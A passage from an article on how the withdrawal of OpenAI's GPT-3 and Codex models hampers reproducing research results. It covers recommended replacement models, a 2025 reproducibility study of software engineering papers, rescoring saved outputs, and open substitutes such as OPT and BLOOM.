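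OpenAI agreed to keep supporting the model for researchers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company hadn't realised "how much people liked this model", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Logan Kilpatrick, who spoke for OpenAI, pointed out that Codex had always been a free, limited beta with strict rate limits. That is a fair response to customers who had built products on it, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to check a paper's results.

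Researchers had to apply for continued access through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that OpenAI alone would decide who got access, and that it hadn't explained who counted as a researcher, how long approval would take or how many people it would accept. Access would last only "for a limited period of time". If the second date in OpenAI's list marks the end of access, that period was a little over nine months.

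They expected OpenAI to keep each dated snapshot of its newer models for only three months, but it kept the March 2023 snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo until September 2024. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models. It can still withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, so a free beta like Codex might not get much more notice today.

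The programme still exists. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits it to people at academic or other research organisations and to nonprofits that do research, and says OpenAI reviews applications four times a year. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, successful applicants get up to $1,000 of credit for "publicly available models". This makes new experiments cheaper, but the programme doesn't appear to give access to withdrawn models.

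### Why the recommended replacements give a different experiment

OpenAI recommended a replacement for each model it withdrew:

| Withdrawn models | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|
| ada, babbage | babbage-002 |
| curie, davinci | davinci-002 |
| text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and all three text-davinci models | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 Turbo at first, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct or gpt-4o in later lists |
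| babbage-002, davinci-002, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini |

These recommendations are for customers who want their software to keep working and are happy if the new model does better. But a researcher who is trying to reproduce a score of 60 and gets 90 has not reproduced the result.

OpenAI also recommended the same replacement for several old models, so comparisons between those models can't be repeated with the replacements. Kojima and colleagues found that text-davinci-001 solved 36.8 percent of the MultiArith problems with worked examples and text-davinci-002 solved 93 percent. Someone who followed OpenAI's advice would test gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct twice and find only random variation. Similarly, ada, babbage, curie and davinci have only two replacements among them, so a curve that had four points would now have two.

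code-davinci-002 was a base model, but all three of its replacements are instruction-tuned. The first suggested replacement, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also had a different interface, which took a conversation as input instead of a text to continue. In July 2023, OpenAI was still working on adding token probabilities to that interface, so a researcher who had used them to measure a model's opinions or confidence couldn't then have run the same test with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

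The recommended replacements are also being retired. A researcher who followed each recommendation would have moved from davinci to davinci-002 and then perhaps to gpt-5-mini, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 11 December 2026, less than three months after davinci-002.

Even a replacement with the same score may behave differently. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. They might share only 40 correct answers, with each getting 30 questions right that the other gets wrong. They would then differ on 60 questions, and a study of which questions a model gets wrong would produce different results for each model.

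### How often do withdrawn models prevent a rerun?

A withdrawn model is only one of several obstacles to reproducing results. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Sixty-nine used OpenAI models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete. The researchers could run five of the 18 studies. They fully reproduced none, partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce three.

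Fifty of the 85 papers were excluded regardless of which model they used, because 35 supplied no code or data and another 15 supplied files too incomplete to repair. Eight identified their model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". The sample may even be better than average at sharing materials, because the researchers included papers from one of the conferences only if they had earned a badge for doing so.

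The researchers then recorded the problems they met in the 18 more promising studies. One study could have several.

| Problem | Studies affected |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting versions of other software | 6 |
| Faulty code | 5 |
| Withdrawn model | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that could not run | 2 |
| Poor handling of errors | 2 |
| Another withdrawn online service | 1 |

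Of the 13 studies that the researchers couldn't run, three used withdrawn models, and all three had at least one other recorded problem. A researcher can sometimes rewrite a missing script or find the right software version, but nobody outside OpenAI can restore a withdrawn model.

The other two studies with withdrawn models were among the five that ran, and both had used GPT-3 variants. One, on summarising computer code, did most of its experiments with code-davinci-002. Angermeir and colleagues could repeat only a comparison that included gpt-3.5-turbo, not the experiments that measured what each part of the method contributed. The other study, on writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), used text-davinci-003 as well as gpt-3.5-turbo, and they could repeat only the gpt-3.5-turbo part.

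They ran most experiments 30 times and the expensive code translation study 15 times. They then calculated the range that should contain 95 percent of results and checked whether the published value fell inside it. The table shows one result from each study.

| Measurement | Published value | 95 percent range of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs translated correctly (%) | 79.9 | 45.6–55.3 |
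| Quality score for summaries of Java code | 16.96 | 18.95–19.63 |
| Regular expressions equivalent to the reference, one attempt | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 |
| Precision in finding security flaws (%) | 75.2 | 53.1–81.5 |
| Accuracy of reading one set of log files | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 |

Random variation can't plausibly explain the first result, because the best of the 15 reruns reached only 56 percent. The original paper used GPT-4 without giving the exact version, so the researchers chose the June 2023 snapshot. They also had to build the software that ran the translated programs. Either the model or the software could have caused the drop, and nobody can tell which without the original GPT-4 version.

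Chance is also a poor explanation for the regular expression results. Of 26 published values, 21 fell outside the range, when only about 1.3 should by chance (26 × 0.05). The model version may be a cause, because the paper specified the June 2023 snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo but its released code didn't, so the researchers used a later one. They also had to reconstruct the missing scoring code, which could have changed the values too.

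For the security flaws, precision varied randomly from 50 to 82 percent over 30 runs with the same settings, so a single run is weak evidence. The published value fell inside this range, but almost any plausible value would have. A noisy result can therefore count as reproduced more easily than a stable one, and the researchers advise caution about this study.

These proportions don't apply directly to GPT-3. The papers date from 2024, when most authors had moved to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so there were still models available to rerun the experiments on. A 2022 paper that tested only davinci or code-davinci-002 can no longer be rerun, however good its code is, because those models are no longer available.

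### Rescoring saved answers

If the original team kept the model's answers, other researchers can check every later step of the evaluation. This is the only method that still uses evidence from the original model. The largest collection of saved answers is probably HELM's, since Liang and colleagues published the prompts and the models' raw answers along with the scores.

Saved model answers could settle some doubts about published GPT-3 scores. For example, code-davinci-002 scored 0 percent on the law school admission test in HELM, and reading its answers would show whether it chose wrongly or answered in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise.

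Saved outputs can also make a comparison fairer without rerunning the models. Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on 100 laptop reviews and text-davinci-002 on 331. If they kept the answers and recorded which reviews they used, someone could rescore text-davinci-002 on only the reviews that both models answered. That would show whether code-davinci-002 was tested on easier reviews.

What rescoring can measure depends on what the team saved. A researcher can estimate pass@k for any k up to 200 if the team saved 200 programs per problem, but only pass@1 if it saved one. If the team saved only the text, nobody can now calculate the probabilities of the answers the model didn't choose, so rescoring can't measure the model's calibration or compare its full distribution of answers to opinion questions with the public's.

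Saved answers also can't show what the model would have done with another prompt. Ullman could still send text-davinci-003 a corrected story, which is how he discovered that an extra space had changed its answer. A reader who found the same mistake in an old prompt today would have reason to doubt the result, but couldn't test a corrected prompt to see whether the result was wrong.

### Repeating the study on other models

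A researcher who needs to change the prompt has to use another model. Kapoor and Narayanan recommended open models such as BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an international group of researchers released in 2022. The developer of an open model can't withdraw copies of the weights that researchers have already downloaded. For example, Microsoft stopped serving Meta's Llama-2-70b on Azure in June 2025, but anyone who had downloaded the model could still run it.

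OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3, is the closest substitute for davinci in design, though the two scored very differently on at least one test. BLOOM is similar in size, but its developers trained it on 46 human languages, while GPT-3's training text was almost entirely English. If BLOOM's results differ from those published for davinci, the cause could therefore be the training text or a flaw in the original study.

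Neither OPT nor BLOOM is a good substitute for text-davinci-003. Both have instruction-tuned versions, OPT-IML and BLOOMZ, but their developers tuned them mainly on benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions. OpenAI's raters greatly preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 tuned on similar tasks. Researchers studying how OpenAI's tuning affected opinions or confidence therefore can't expect the same effect from these models.

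If a finding recurs on OPT, that is evidence that it applies to large base models more generally, but it doesn't confirm the exact score reported for davinci. If the finding doesn't recur, the original result could be wrong or the two models could differ. To help tell which, researchers can first test OPT on questions for which they have davinci's saved answers. The more closely the two models agree on individual questions, the more a later failure to reproduce the finding counts against the original result.

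For a general claim about language models, it is better to test several unrelated models than to look for a single stand-in. Suppose a paper claims that solved examples improve some ability, and the scores rise in all five of the model families tested. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each family, this would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time:

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.03$$

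This calculation requires the families to be independent. Code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would together count as one, because they share a base model.

In reruns of the code summarisation study, the proposed prompting method still did slightly better than the simpler one for Java, but worse for Python and PHP. Its advantage therefore can't be generalised to all versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, let alone to other developers' models. Angermeir and colleagues suggest comparing commercial models with open ones to limit the harm when a commercial model becomes unavailable. About half of the 85 papers made no such comparison, and Angermeir and colleagues didn't test whether the papers that did were easier to reproduce.

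A trend that survives a change of model isn't always informative. In the study of regular expressions, the share of problems solved still rose between one attempt and ten, which Angermeir and colleagues mention as a point in the study's favour. But the study counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the share can't fall with more attempts, and this trend would appear with any model.

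Tests on later models can't show how GPT-3 behaved. GPT-4 avoided nearly all the intuitive errors that text-davinci-003 made, but that doesn't make the earlier result wrong. Later models may have learned from the published questions and from papers that discuss the answers. Researchers can write new questions to avoid this, but they can no longer find out how davinci would have answered them.
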